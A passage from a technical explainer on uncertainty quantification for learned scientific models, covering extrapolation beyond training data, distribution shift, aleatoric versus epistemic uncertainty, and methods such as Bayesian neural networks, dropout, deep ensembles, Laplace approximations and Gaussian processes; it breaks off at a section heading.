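# Uncertainty Quantification for Learned Scientific Models: Bayesian Neural Networks, Sensitivity Analysis and Prediction Outside the Training Data

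## What is a learned scientific model, and when does it leave its training data?

Uncertainty quantification is the practice of stating how wrong a prediction may be, using an error bar, an interval or a full probability distribution. Physicists have long done this for measurements, but it has become harder as chemistry, fluid dynamics and climate science have come to rely on learned scientific models. A learned scientific model represents a natural or engineered system with an input-output relation fitted to data, usually by a neural network. A neural network is a flexible function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training tunes until the outputs match a set of examples. Scientists often build learned models to ask about conditions that nobody has measured or simulated yet, where the fitted relation has the least support from data.

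### Four kinds of learned model

A surrogate is a fast learned model that approximates a slow simulation. An engineer runs the simulation for a range of designs, fits a network to the results and then uses the network in place of the simulation. *A Surrogate model for High Temperature Superconducting Magnets to Predict Current Distribution* (2025) describes a network that is several orders of magnitude faster than a finite-element calculation. That calculation divides the magnet into small cells and solves the equations on each. The network saves time even after counting the roughly 5,000 seconds needed to train it. It also stayed accurate moderately outside the range of its training examples, up to a limit that its builders found using the finite-element calculation.

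Sometimes a model is needed to predict conditions outside its training data. Imperial College London's *Predicting fusion ignition* recounts a shot at the National Ignition Facility, where lasers implode a capsule of hydrogen fuel. A week beforehand, a prediction based on past data, large-scale simulation and statistical learning gave the design about a 50% chance of ignition, far more than any earlier design. A model restricted to designs the facility had already fired could not have made this prediction. The shot released 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.1 megajoules of laser light.

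A closure, which climate scientists call a parameterization, represents processes too small for a simulation's grid. The cells of a global atmosphere model may be 100 km wide. Storms are much smaller, so the model needs a rule that estimates their net heating and drying from the cell's average state alone. In *Climate-Invariant Machine Learning*, Beucler, Gentine and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks to estimate these effects, using simulations fine enough to represent storms explicitly. Nobody can observe the future climate, so a closure trained on the historical record must extrapolate when it is used for climate projection.

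Early closures extrapolated badly. In *Deep learning to represent sub-grid processes in climate models* (2018), a network trained on one reference climate ran stably when sea temperatures were in places up to 3 K beyond that climate's, but gave unrealistic heating when the whole ocean warmed by 4 K. A network trained only on the warm climate failed at the poles of the reference climate, which were colder than anything in its data. Similarly, *Using machine learning to parameterize moist convection* (2018) reports that a random forest, which averages many decision trees, captured the warming only when its training data included both climates. The problem is still open, and *Evaluating the prediction of subgrid eddy kinetic energy* (2026), on closures for ocean eddies, lists unseen regimes among the main obstacles to adoption.

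An interatomic potential is a function that gives the energy of a set of atoms, and the forces on them, from their positions. Chemists fit the potential to a few thousand slow quantum-mechanical calculations, then use it to simulate how the material moves, melts or breaks. During the simulation, the atoms can move into arrangements that are not in the training set. Other users set out to simulate such arrangements, for example at pressures that are hard to reach in a laboratory. Kohata (2026), in *Generalizing Abell–Tersoff bond-order potential with explicit high-order many-body correlations*, still describes reliability far beyond the training data as a significant challenge.

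AI weather models learn from a few decades of past atmospheric states how the weather at one moment leads to the weather some hours later. People most need forecasts of record-breaking heat, but by definition the local record contains nothing as hot. A physics-based model solves equations that stay the same when a record is broken, whereas a learned model has no such assurance beyond its training data. Still, the newest evidence indicates that going beyond the record does not by itself make a forecast bad. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, compared four AI systems that forecast a range of outcomes with the leading European physics-based ensemble on records set in 2022. The AI systems scored better on heat and cold records at almost every lead time, though their advantage on wind faded for deeper records and longer leads. *Probabilistic AI models outperform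 numerical weather prediction models* (2026) agrees about heat but adds that its results do not rule out limits to extrapolation.

### Where the training data end

The training distribution is the probability distribution from which the training examples come. It describes which inputs occur, how often, and with what outputs. A new case is in-distribution if it comes from the same distribution and out-of-distribution otherwise. Interpolation is prediction within the range of inputs that the training data cover, and extrapolation is prediction outside it.

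The boundary of the training data is easy to see when a model has only one input. Valdenegro-Toro (2026) fits a network to a sine curve between −π and π in his lecture notes, *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. The network fits well inside that interval, but its predictions depart from the curve outside it. Predictions outside the training data depend more on the fitting method than on the data. A linear regression continues its line. A random forest returns the outputs of its nearest training examples, however far away the new input is. A neural network's predictions depend on its weights and activation functions, and Beucler and colleagues found that different ways of training on the same data gave drastically different predictions outside it.

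When a model has many inputs, checking each one against its own minimum and maximum in the training data misses unusual combinations of ordinary values. The usual geometric fix is to use the convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains all the training points. In two dimensions, it is the area enclosed by a rubber band stretched around pins placed at those points. Every point in the hull is a weighted average of training points, with non-negative weights that sum to one. By this definition, a prediction interpolates if its input lies in the hull and extrapolates otherwise.

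Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, showed that in high dimensions this definition counts almost every new point as extrapolation, even when it comes from the same distribution as the training data. They start from a 1988 theorem about *N* points spread uniformly through a ball in *d* dimensions. As *d* grows, the probability that a new point from the same ball falls inside the hull of those points tends to 1 if *N* exceeds 2^(*d*/2)/*d*, and to 0 if *N* is smaller. At 100 dimensions that threshold is about eleven trillion points. They found a similar effect in the internal features that a trained image network computes for ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs. The share of test images inside the hull of the training images was 90% with 10 features, 26% with 20 and 1% with 30. Yet the test images came from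 the same collection as the training images, and the network classifies such images well.

*Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* (2022) objects that images occupy only a low-dimensional surface in the space of possible pixel values, so interpolation should mean something closer to staying on that surface. The 2021 paper had partly anticipated this objection. Even for data on a one-dimensional curve, the number of points needed to keep new ones inside the hull grows exponentially with the dimension of the smallest flat space containing the curve, which is high if the curve bends through many dimensions. This defends the theorem about hulls but doesn't address the suggestion that hulls are the wrong thing to measure.

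Evidence from chemistry supports the suggestion. *Exploring the robust extrapolation of high-dimensional machine learning potentials* (Zeni, Anelli and colleagues, 2021) described atomic surroundings by the directions in which they vary most. Every test case lay inside the hull of the training cases when two such directions were used, but almost none did with 10 to 20, even for a cluster of 13 gold atoms that vibrated without rearranging. Yet the potentials needed those extra directions to reach their best accuracy. A test that flags every case outside the hull would therefore flag nearly every accurate prediction.

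The density of training data around a test point was a better guide to error. For each test point, Zeni and colleagues found the nearest *k* training points and the volume *V* they occupy, and estimated the local density as (*k* − 1)/(*MV*), where *M* is the size of the training set. Average force errors rose as this density fell. The exact relation depended on the material, the model and the way of describing the atoms, so there is no universal density below which a prediction counts as extrapolation.

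In climate science, the choice of variables also affects whether new conditions lie outside the training data. As the air warms, the amount of water vapour in it rises far past its old range, while relative humidity stays mostly between 0 and 1. A warmer climate can therefore lie mostly inside the training data when moisture is described by relative humidity. Beucler and colleagues base their closures on this fact.

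### Three ways to fail

A model predicts an outcome *Y* from inputs *X*. The distribution of *X* can change between training and use, and so can the relation between *X* and *Y*. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, measure how much each change contributes to a loss of accuracy. In their example, a model trained on census data from West Virginia predicts whether people are employed. It was right for 70% of people there and 61% in Maryland. To isolate the effect of a changed relation, they compare the model's errors in the two states only over the kinds of people common in both. The rest of the loss comes from the difference in the mix of people.

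**Unfamiliar inputs.** The laws of nature are the same as in training, but the training data don't cover the input. A potential fitted at room pressure fails this way when used at a million atmospheres, as does a model given a new combination of familiar values. In *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2*, Clark, Arcomano and colleagues (2026) studied ACE, a learned emulator of the global atmosphere. One earlier version had learned from climates in which the ocean had already adjusted to the carbon dioxide level. Its training data included quadrupled carbon dioxide and a cool ocean, but never both at once. When the researchers abruptly quadrupled carbon dioxide, the emulated atmosphere jumped almost immediately to its fully warmed state and failed to conserve energy. They fixed this with new simulations that varied ocean temperature and carbon dioxide independently,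 redrawing the carbon dioxide level at random every 30 days.

**The relation between inputs *X* and outcomes *Y* can change** even when the inputs look ordinary, for instance because an instrument has drifted since the training data were collected. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) points out that where the training data contain no inputs, they don't determine a relation between *X* and *Y*, so whether the relation has changed there has no definite answer.

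When the relation between inputs and outputs changes, it is often only because a variable the model doesn't receive has changed. For example, the networks of Beucler and colleagues receive the temperature and humidity of a column of air but not its carbon dioxide level. If that level rose, a column with the same temperature and humidity would absorb and emit heat differently, but the networks would receive the same inputs.

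Adding a missing variable does not always solve the problem. Henn, Bretherton and colleagues (2026) compared eight AI weather and climate models in *AIMIP Phase 1*. They withheld carbon dioxide from the inputs because it rises steadily, which lets a network infer the date and learn when past events happened. Without it, one version of ACE underestimated the historical warming that its predecessor had reproduced. But Yermakov, Arcomano and colleagues (2026) note in *Variable Masking for Climate Emulation in ACE* that several other models recovered most of the trend from sea temperatures alone. A missing variable causes errors when the remaining inputs stop carrying its information, or when the network never learned to extract that information.

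These differences matter for error bars. A method that compares new inputs with the training inputs may detect an unfamiliar one. But if the input looks ordinary and a hidden variable has changed, no calculation from the input and the old training data can reveal the problem.

### Noise and ignorance

Suppose a chemist measures the rate of a reaction a thousand times near 30 °C with a crude instrument whose readings scatter by 5%, and three times between 80 and 100 °C with an excellent one whose readings scatter by 0.1%. Near 30 °C the average rate is known to about 0.2%, but the next crude reading may still be off by 5%, and taking another thousand will not change that. Between 80 and 100 °C each reading would repeat almost perfectly, but many different curves pass through three points, and the chemist cannot tell which is right.

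The scatter near 30 °C is aleatoric uncertainty, the spread in the outcome that remains for given inputs and a given class of models, however much data one collects. The doubt about the curve is epistemic uncertainty. It comes from not knowing the right model, and data or better modelling can in principle reduce it. A standard formula splits the variance of a prediction into an aleatoric part and an epistemic part, although researchers dispute whether the computed parts measure these two kinds of uncertainty.

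The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on what the model includes. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) shows two classes of data points that overlap when plotted against one feature but separate cleanly when a second is added, so the apparent noise came from a missing variable. Adding variables can't always remove uncertainty, since under standard quantum mechanics no extra input would predict when a particular atom decays.

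Physicists have an older pair of terms, statistical and systematic uncertainty, which Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026) argue convincingly in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* do not correspond to aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Statistical uncertainty shrinks as data accumulate, and aleatoric uncertainty by definition does not, so no uncertainty can be both. For example, the error bar on a radioactive decay rate is statistical because it narrows as more decays are counted, but it is also epistemic because it expresses ignorance of a fixed number. The randomness of each decay is aleatoric and persists even with infinite data, so they class it as systematic. Hüllermeier and Waegeman, however, equate the two pairs outright, and the cosmologist François Lanusse said in a 2022 discussion that included Koumoutsakos and Papadimitriou that the pairs "broadly map" onto each other.

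Haußmann and colleagues then divide epistemic uncertainty into four sources.

| Source | What causes it | What reduces it | Does more data of the same kind remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training variability | Random starting weights and the order of the examples lead to different networks from identical data | Better optimisation, or combining several networks | Not without better training |
| Limited data | Another sample of the same size would have given a different best fit | More data | Yes |
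| Misspecification | No setting of the model's parameters reproduces the true relation | A richer class of models, or better assumptions | No |
| Domain shift | Conditions in use differ from those in training | Data from the new conditions, recalibration or expert knowledge | No |

Misspecification can make error bars misleading. If a chemist fits a straight line to a curved relation, more readings shrink the uncertainty about the best line's slope and height towards zero, but they don't remove the error that comes from using a straight line.

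The term "domain shift" covers two of the failures described earlier. Haußmann and colleagues give a formula for it that measures the distance between the true relation in training and the true relation in use. That distance is zero for the potential at high pressure, because the atoms obey the same quantum mechanics, but the prediction can still be badly wrong. Their verbal definition is wider and includes any query outside the region that the data support.

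The central question for all these models is whether the reported uncertainty rises when the prediction fails, which the definitions don't guarantee. Haußmann and colleagues warn that this depends on the method, and that most methods have calibrated error bars (ones that agree with the errors observed) only when new cases come from the training distribution. Lanusse advised physicists that high epistemic uncertainty is enough to show that a model is poorly constrained, but that a poorly constrained model can also report low uncertainty. On that advice, a large error bar is a reason to run the slow simulation or take another measurement, but a small one is no reason to trust the prediction until somebody has compared error bars with actual errors outside the training data.

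## How does a neural network produce an error bar?

Ordinary training gives each weight a single value, and the trained network predicts one number with no indication of how far off it may be. A Bayesian neural network (BNN) instead has a probability distribution over its weights. Each set of weights drawn from that distribution gives its own prediction, and the spread of those predictions represents epistemic uncertainty. A second output can estimate the noise in the data.

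The physicist David MacKay and the statistician Radford Neal developed Bayesian neural networks in the 1990s, for networks that are tiny by today's standards. Most methods now in common use date from 2015 to 2017, when machine-learning researchers found ways to reduce the computation enough to use the approach on large networks.

### From Bayes' rule to a prediction

Let *w* stand for all the weights together and *D* for the training data. Bayes' rule gives the posterior, the distribution over weights once the data are in:

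*p*(*w* | *D*) = *p*(*D* | *w*) *p*(*w*) / *p*(*D*)

The prior *p*(*w*) expresses which weights are plausible before any data arrive. The likelihood *p*(*D* | *w*) is the probability of the observed outcomes if the network with weights *w* is correct. The evidence *p*(*D*) is the likelihood averaged over the whole prior, and dividing by it makes the posterior integrate to one.

Ordinary training finds a peak of this distribution. Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues (2021), in *Laplace Redux*, set out the correspondence. The usual training loss is the negative logarithm of the likelihood. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, is the negative logarithm of a Gaussian prior centred on zero. Minimising their sum therefore gives the most probable weights. A Bayesian prediction uses the whole distribution instead of its peak:

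*p*(*y* | *x*, *D*) = ∫ *p*(*y* | *x*, *w*) *p*(*w* | *D*) d*w*

In words, every possible network predicts the outcome *y* for the input *x*, and its prediction counts in proportion to its posterior probability.

Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a useful network. Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015), in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, attribute this to the number of weights and the form of the network, whose nonlinear layers leave no formula for the integral. Even the small turbulence closure in *Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures* (Grogan, Dhulipala and colleagues, 2025) has 963 weights, so trying ten values of each would mean evaluating 10^963 networks. The evidence is an integral over the same space, so the posterior can't be computed exactly either, and practical methods use an approximation.

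### A second output for the noise

Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, gave a network two outputs, a mean μ and a noise variance σ², both of which depend on the input. For a training example with outcome *y*, the loss is

(*y* − μ)² / (2σ²) + ½ log σ²

which is the negative logarithm of a Gaussian distribution, apart from a constant. A larger σ² softens the penalty for a miss but increases the logarithm. For an error of fixed size, setting the derivative with respect to σ² to zero gives σ² = (*y* − μ)². If the outcomes scatter by about 0.3 around the predicted mean, training therefore pushes the variance output towards 0.09. Nobody has to supply examples of the right variance. Noisy examples also pull less on the mean, because a larger variance divides their errors. In practice the network outputs log σ², which can take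 any value and avoids division by zero.

Data can be noisy even without measurement error. Pash, Hassanaly and Yellapantula (2024), in *a priori Uncertainty Quantification of Reacting Turbulence Closure Models*, trained a BNN with these two outputs as a closure for turbulent flames, using about 7.9 million points from detailed simulations. The simulations have no such error, but averaging them onto a coarser grid discards detail, and the resulting variation in outcomes counts as noise for the network.

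A two-output network with one fixed set of weights estimates only this aleatoric part. The epistemic part needs a distribution over weights.

### Variational inference, step by step

Variational inference replaces the integral with an optimisation. The modeller chooses a family of simple distributions *q*(*w*) with adjustable parameters and searches for the member closest to the posterior. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log ratio of two distributions:

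KL(*q* ‖ posterior) = E[log *q*(*w*) − log *p*(*w* | *D*)]

Here E means an average over weights drawn from *q*. The divergence is zero when the distributions coincide and positive otherwise.

This formula contains the unknown posterior. Bayes' rule, however, splits its logarithm into log *p*(*D* | *w*) + log *p*(*w*) − log *p*(*D*). Substituting that and rearranging gives

log *p*(*D*) = { E[log *p*(*D* | *w*)] − KL(*q* ‖ prior) } + KL(*q* ‖ posterior)

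The last divergence cannot be negative, so the quantity in braces, called the evidence lower bound, never exceeds the log evidence. The left-hand side does not depend on *q*, so raising the bound reduces the divergence from the posterior by the same amount. Computing the bound requires only the likelihood, the prior and *q*.

The bound rewards weights that fit the data, through E[log *p*(*D* | *w*)], and penalises *q* for being far from the prior. Without the penalty, *q* would shrink onto a single best-fitting set of weights. With no data, *q* would equal the prior, and it generally narrows as examples accumulate because the fit term sums over more of them and increasingly outweighs the penalty.

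Blundell and colleagues made this practical with a method called Bayes by Backprop. It uses a mean-field Gaussian, which treats the weights as independent and doubles the number of parameters by giving each weight its own mean μ and standard deviation σ. (These are different from the network's two outputs.) For a zero-mean Gaussian prior with variance τ², each weight contributes log(τ/σ) + (σ² + μ²)/(2τ²) − ½ to the divergence from the prior.

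The fit term is still an average over random weights, and a random draw has no derivative with respect to μ and σ. The remedy, reparameterization, is to draw the randomness separately and then shift and scale it. Each training step goes as follows:

1. Draw a number ε from a standard Gaussian for every weight.
2. Set *w* = μ + σε. To keep σ positive, compute it as log(1 + e^ρ) from an unrestricted number ρ.
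3. Run the network with these weights and compute log *q*(*w*) − log *p*(*w*) − log *p*(*D* | *w*).
4. Find the derivatives with respect to μ and ρ by backpropagation, the standard method for training networks, and adjust both to lower the result.

For a weight with μ = 0.5 and σ = 0.1, a draw of ε = −1.2 gives *w* = 0.38. If μ rises by 0.01, so does *w*, and if σ rises by 0.01, *w* falls by 0.012. Training can therefore adjust both numbers as it adjusts an ordinary weight. To make a prediction after training, the user draws several complete sets of weights and runs the network once with each.

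The true posterior of a network is not a product of independent Gaussians, so the approximation has some error even when the search finds the best fit. Haußmann and colleagues warn that the resulting intervals may stay miscalibrated no matter how much data is added. They also note that a mean-field Gaussian tends to fit only one peak of a posterior that may have many.

Training is also harder. Valdenegro-Toro reports that Bayes by Backprop needs several times more passes through the data than ordinary training and fails to converge for large models. One cause is that all examples in a batch share a single draw of the weights. Flipout, a refinement, multiplies the draw by a different random pattern of +1 and −1 for each example, which makes training more stable. Giving distributions only to the weights of the output layer is faster but produces poorer uncertainty estimates.

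### Splitting the variance

Draws from a two-output BNN supply both kinds of uncertainty. For one set of weights *w*, let *m* be the predicted mean and *s*² the predicted noise variance. A variance is the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean, so with these weights the mean of *y*² is *s*² + *m*². Averaging over all the weights gives E[*s*²] + E[*m*²]. The overall mean of *y* is E[*m*], and subtracting its square leaves

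Var(*y*) = E[*s*²] + (E[*m*²] − E[*m*]²) = E[*s*²] + Var(*m*)

This is the law of total variance. The average noise E[*s*²] is the aleatoric part, and the disagreement between the means, Var(*m*), is the epistemic part. Suppose that five weight draws give these predictions for one input:

| Weight draw | Predicted mean | Predicted noise variance | Squared distance of the mean from 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
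| 1 | 2.0 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 2.2 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| **Average** | **2.0** | **0.12** | **0.08** |

The aleatoric variance is 0.12, the epistemic variance is 0.08 and the total is 0.20. The standard deviation is the square root of the total, about 0.45, so a 95% interval under a Gaussian approximation runs from about 1.1 to 2.9. If more data brought all five means into agreement, the total variance would fall only to 0.12, the aleatoric part.

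Five draws give only a rough estimate of the epistemic variance. Dividing the sum of squared distances by four instead of five, the usual correction for small samples, would raise it from 0.08 to 0.10. If the posterior is approximate, the epistemic variance measures the spread of the approximation, which may differ from that of the true posterior.

When a network predicts a class instead of a number, entropy replaces variance as the measure of uncertainty. Entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread over the classes. If two weight draws both give a class a probability of 0.5, their predictions for that class are the same, and each is uncertain. If one gives 0.9 and the other 0.1, the average is still 0.5, but much of the uncertainty comes from the difference between the predictions. The epistemic part is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual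 predictions.

### Why the prior is hard to choose

The most common prior is a Gaussian centred on zero with the same variance for every weight. *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2026) advocates this prior. *laplax* (2025), which presents a software library for approximate posteriors, argues that it harms calibration because it treats the weights as independent, contrary to how real networks behave. It adds that a good prior on weights is "virtually impossible" to formulate because individual weights have no interpretable meaning.

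A network with two weights and output *w*₁*w*₂*x*, a straight line through the origin, shows the difficulty. The weights (2, 3) and (1, 6) both give a slope of 6, so they describe the same function, yet a standard Gaussian prior makes (2, 3) about 160,000 times as probable as (1, 6). The slope is a product of two Gaussian numbers but is not itself Gaussian, since it has more values near zero and more very large ones. A scientist with a belief about the slope has no simple way to express it through the weights. *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) notes that every weight prior implies a prior over functions, but the surplus of weights in a large network makes it hard to tell which one.

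The choice of prior matters most where data are scarce. Blundell and colleagues used a fixed mixture of a wide and a narrow Gaussian. When they let training adjust the prior as well, the results got worse, which they attributed to the prior quickly fitting the poor initial weights. Pash and colleagues updated the mean of their prior after every pass through the data but held its variance constant. They acknowledge that the prior term then acts as a data-driven penalty. It no longer represents a belief held before seeing the data, so the method is not fully Bayesian.

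A more direct approach is to state the prior over functions. A scientist may know that a quantity varies smoothly or repeats every year without knowing which distribution of weights would express this. *Hi-fi functional priors by learning activations* (2025) describes how to make a BNN reproduce such a prior by fitting both the distribution of the weights and the shape of the activation functions. The *laplax* library lets users specify a prior over functions directly, which suits problems with known boundary conditions.

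### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout began as a way to reduce overfitting. Each training step sets a random selection of the network's units to zero, so that the network cannot rely on any one of them. Engineers normally switch dropout off before making predictions, but Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, left it on. They ran the same input through the network many times, disabling a new random selection of units each time, and took the variance of the outputs as the epistemic uncertainty. The aleatoric part is a noise variance, either constant or predicted. The method works on any network already trained with dropout.

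Gal and Ghahramani proved that training with dropout and weight decay is a form of variational inference. It approximates the posterior of a deep Gaussian process, which is a stack of the Gaussian processes described below. In the approximating family, the weights leading out of each unit either take their learned values or are all zero.

In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) object to treating dropout as an approximation to a posterior. They argue that a sensible approximation must depend on the training data, but users often choose the dropout rate without looking at the data. They find it more plausible to interpret dropout as an average over many networks that share weights.

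The variance that dropout produces need not shrink as training data accumulate. If a unit in the last hidden layer is active 90% of the time and adds an amount *c* to the output when active, it contributes 0.09*c*² to the variance. Training can change *c*, but the formula is the same for a hundred examples or a million. In a simple regression test by Valdenegro-Toro, the uncertainty from dropout looked much the same for small and large training sets.

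Valdenegro-Toro gives 10% to 50% as typical dropout rates, but Grogan and colleagues report 0.1% for their turbulence closure. At 0.1%, more than nine in ten runs through such a small network would disable no units.

### Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble consists of several networks with the same design that start from different random weights. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues recommend using five. Each member trains on all the data in its own random order. The loss of a neural network has many low points, so the members end up with different weights that fit the data about equally well. Their predictions agree where the data constrain them and may disagree elsewhere. Each member has the two outputs, and the same variance formula applies, with members in place of weight draws.

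Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also tried training each member on a random resample of the data, an older way to make members differ, but this made the predictions worse. A resample of the same size contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and deep networks do better with more data. In a test with 20 points from a noisy cubic curve, the uncertainty estimates were worse when they used only the spread of the members' means than when each member was also trained to predict its own variance.

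The ensemble method does not compute a posterior, and its inventors presented it as an alternative to BNNs. They argued that Bayesian averaging assumes one of the candidate models is correct and gradually concentrates on the best one, while an ensemble keeps combining its members, which can help when none is correct. Others interpret the method in Bayesian terms. Haußmann and colleagues consider it reasonable to expect each member to find a different peak of the posterior, whereas a mean-field Gaussian covers only one.

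Ensemble members may still converge to similar functions, and their disagreement then underestimates the uncertainty. Repulsive ensembles counter this by penalising members whose outputs are alike. In an idealised derivation, the members then approximate draws from the posterior.

When networks differ only in their random starting weights, the spread of their predictions mainly measures how much training varies from run to run, not directly the uncertainty due to limited data. The NNPDF project in particle physics, which estimates how quarks and gluons share a proton's momentum, fits each network to a different artificial replica of the measurements, so the spread also reflects the limits of the data.

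### Laplace and last-layer approximations

The Laplace approximation, which MacKay brought to neural networks, starts from a trained network. The logarithm of a Gaussian is an upside-down parabola, and the logarithm of the posterior resembles one near its peak, so the method approximates the posterior with a Gaussian centered at the trained weights. Its covariance matrix Σ is the inverse of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. The more steeply the loss rises when a weight changes, the better the data determine that weight and the smaller its variance.

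In a model *y* = *wx* with noise variance 1, prior variance 1 and training inputs 1, 2 and 3, the second derivative of the loss is 1² + 2² + 3² = 14 from the data plus 1 from the prior, or 15. The variance of *w* is therefore 1/15. At *x* = 3, the epistemic variance is 3²/15 = 0.6, and adding the noise variance gives 1.6. For a network, the total variance is JᵀΣJ + σ², where J contains the derivative of the output with respect to each weight, Σ is the covariance matrix of the weights and σ² is the noise variance. This formula requires no random draws, although users can also sample weights from the Gaussian.

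The Hessian of a network with a million weights has a trillion entries, so software keeps only its diagonal or compresses the block belonging to each layer. The last-layer version treats everything before the final layer as fixed. The final layer is then a linear regression on the features that the earlier layers compute, and its posterior is exactly Gaussian if the prior and noise are Gaussian. Daxberger and colleagues made this version the default in their software, and users can apply it to a network they have downloaded. The last-layer version ignores uncertainty in the features, and even an approximation over all the weights describes only the neighbourhood of one solution.

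### Sampling the posterior itself

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) moves randomly through the space of weights, visiting each region in proportion to its posterior probability. In the simplest version, the algorithm proposes a small random change from *w* to *w*′. It accepts the change with probability *p*(*w*′ | *D*)/*p*(*w* | *D*), or always if this ratio exceeds one. The unknown evidence divides both posteriors, so it cancels. After a long enough run, the visited weights are draws from the true posterior.

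With thousands of weights, a large random change almost always makes the fit worse, and small changes explore very slowly. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which Neal applied to neural networks, makes better proposals. It treats the weights as the position of a particle moving over a landscape whose height is the negative log posterior. The algorithm gives the particle a random push, follows its motion for a number of steps and proposes its final position. An acceptance test then corrects for errors in the simulated motion. Each step needs derivatives over the whole dataset, which rules the method out for most large problems. Some variants use a random subset of the data at each step, but this biases the result.

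Researchers therefore use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo mainly as a standard for judging methods that need less computation. Haußmann and colleagues compared several methods on a small artificial task, separating two interlocking crescents of points. They measured the Brier score, the average squared difference between predicted probabilities and outcomes, where lower is better. A single network scored 0.063, an ensemble of ten 0.060, mean-field variational inference 0.049 and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo 0.047. The last two scores differ by less than the variation between repeated runs.

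The test points came from the same distribution as the training data, so the scores are weak evidence about extrapolation. The researchers had removed a square from the middle of the training data, and a map of the uncertainties showed that the methods treated this gap differently, which the scores did not show. Variational inference labeled the uncertainty there as aleatoric, meaning due to noise, although it came from missing data. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo cleanly separated the two kinds of uncertainty.

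### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process avoids weights altogether by placing the prior directly on functions. The modeller chooses a kernel *k*(*x*, *x*′), which gives the covariance between the function's values at two inputs. Nearby inputs usually have a high covariance, so their outputs are likely to be similar. For a prior mean of zero and Gaussian noise of variance σ², the prediction at a new input *x*′ has an exact mean and variance:

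mean = **k**ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹**y**

variance = *k*(*x*′, *x*′) − **k**ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹**k**

Here K is the matrix of covariances between all pairs of training inputs, **k** is the vector of covariances between the new input and each training input, **y** is the vector of training outcomes, and I is the identity matrix. The variance is the prior variance minus the reduction due to the training data. It describes uncertainty about the function, and the variance for a noisy measurement is larger by σ².

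With one noise-free training point and the common kernel exp(−*d*²/2ℓ²), where *d* is the distance between two inputs and ℓ is the length scale, the variance is 1 − exp(−*d*²/ℓ²). It is 0 at the training point, 0.22 at *d* = ℓ/2 and 0.63 at *d* = ℓ. Once the kernel is fixed, the error bar depends on where the measurements were taken but not on the training outcomes **y**, which do not appear in the variance formula. In practice, users fit the length scale to the outcomes, and a badly fitted kernel gives a misleading error bar.

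The Gaussian process posterior is exact for a given kernel. *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations* (Collins, Huerta and colleagues, 2026) describes a fully Bayesian version that also gives the kernel's settings a prior and averages over them. Neal showed that a neural network with one hidden layer and random weights becomes a Gaussian process as the layer grows infinitely wide.

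The matrix K limits the size of the dataset. Doubling the number of points multiplies the computation needed for exact training by eight. For the flame data of Pash and colleagues, K would have about 62 trillion entries and take up about 500 terabytes.

### What scientists use now

The methods differ in where their cost falls and in the errors that remain when computing time is unlimited.

| Method | Extra cost of training | Extra cost of each prediction | What more computing cannot correct |
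|---|---|---|---|
| Variational inference | Twice the parameters; slower, less stable training | One run per weight draw | The chosen family does not contain the true posterior |
| Monte Carlo dropout | None if the network already uses dropout | One run per random selection of units | The spread depends on the chosen dropout rate |
| Deep ensemble | One full training per extra member | One run per member | Members are not draws from the posterior |
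| Last-layer Laplace | A short calculation after training | Very little | The earlier layers count as certain |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | Many passes over the full dataset | One run per stored draw | A wrong model or prior |
| Gaussian process | Grows with the cube of the number of data points | Grows with the square of that number | A wrong kernel |

Deep ensembles are the usual first choice for large networks. Haußmann and colleagues count them among the most widely used practical methods, and Valdenegro-Toro calls them "a very strong baseline". Using 80,000 training points, Grogan and colleagues compared dropout, variational inference, a Gaussian process and an ensemble of 40 networks. They judged the ensemble the most viable for large turbulence closures, mainly because the Gaussian process, though more accurate, required far more computation.

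Physicists mostly train BNNs with variational inference, which Haußmann and colleagues describe as a scalable default. Such networks have classified particle jets, replaced slow calculations of particle collisions and estimated the redshifts of galaxies. Some physicists use evidential deep learning, in which a single network estimates both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in one run. Critics have found that its epistemic estimate may not vanish even with unlimited data. Other physicists use conformal prediction, which sets the width of an interval from errors on held-out cases.

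Surrogates for expensive simulations often have only a few hundred training runs, and Gaussian processes remain among the most widely used methods in that setting. Collins and colleagues left BNNs out of their comparison, writing that in many practical settings the uncertainty estimates of neural networks are not yet as reliable as those of Gaussian processes and other established statistical surrogates.

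## Do the two kinds of uncertainty measure what their names say?

The variance formula always gives two parts that add up to the total, but the algebra doesn't guarantee that the aleatoric part measures noise or that the epistemic part measures ignorance. Scientists use these labels to decide how to reduce the uncertainty. They will collect more data if the epistemic part is large, and look for a better instrument or an extra input if the aleatoric part is large. Either effort may be wasted if the labels are wrong.

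### A test for the split

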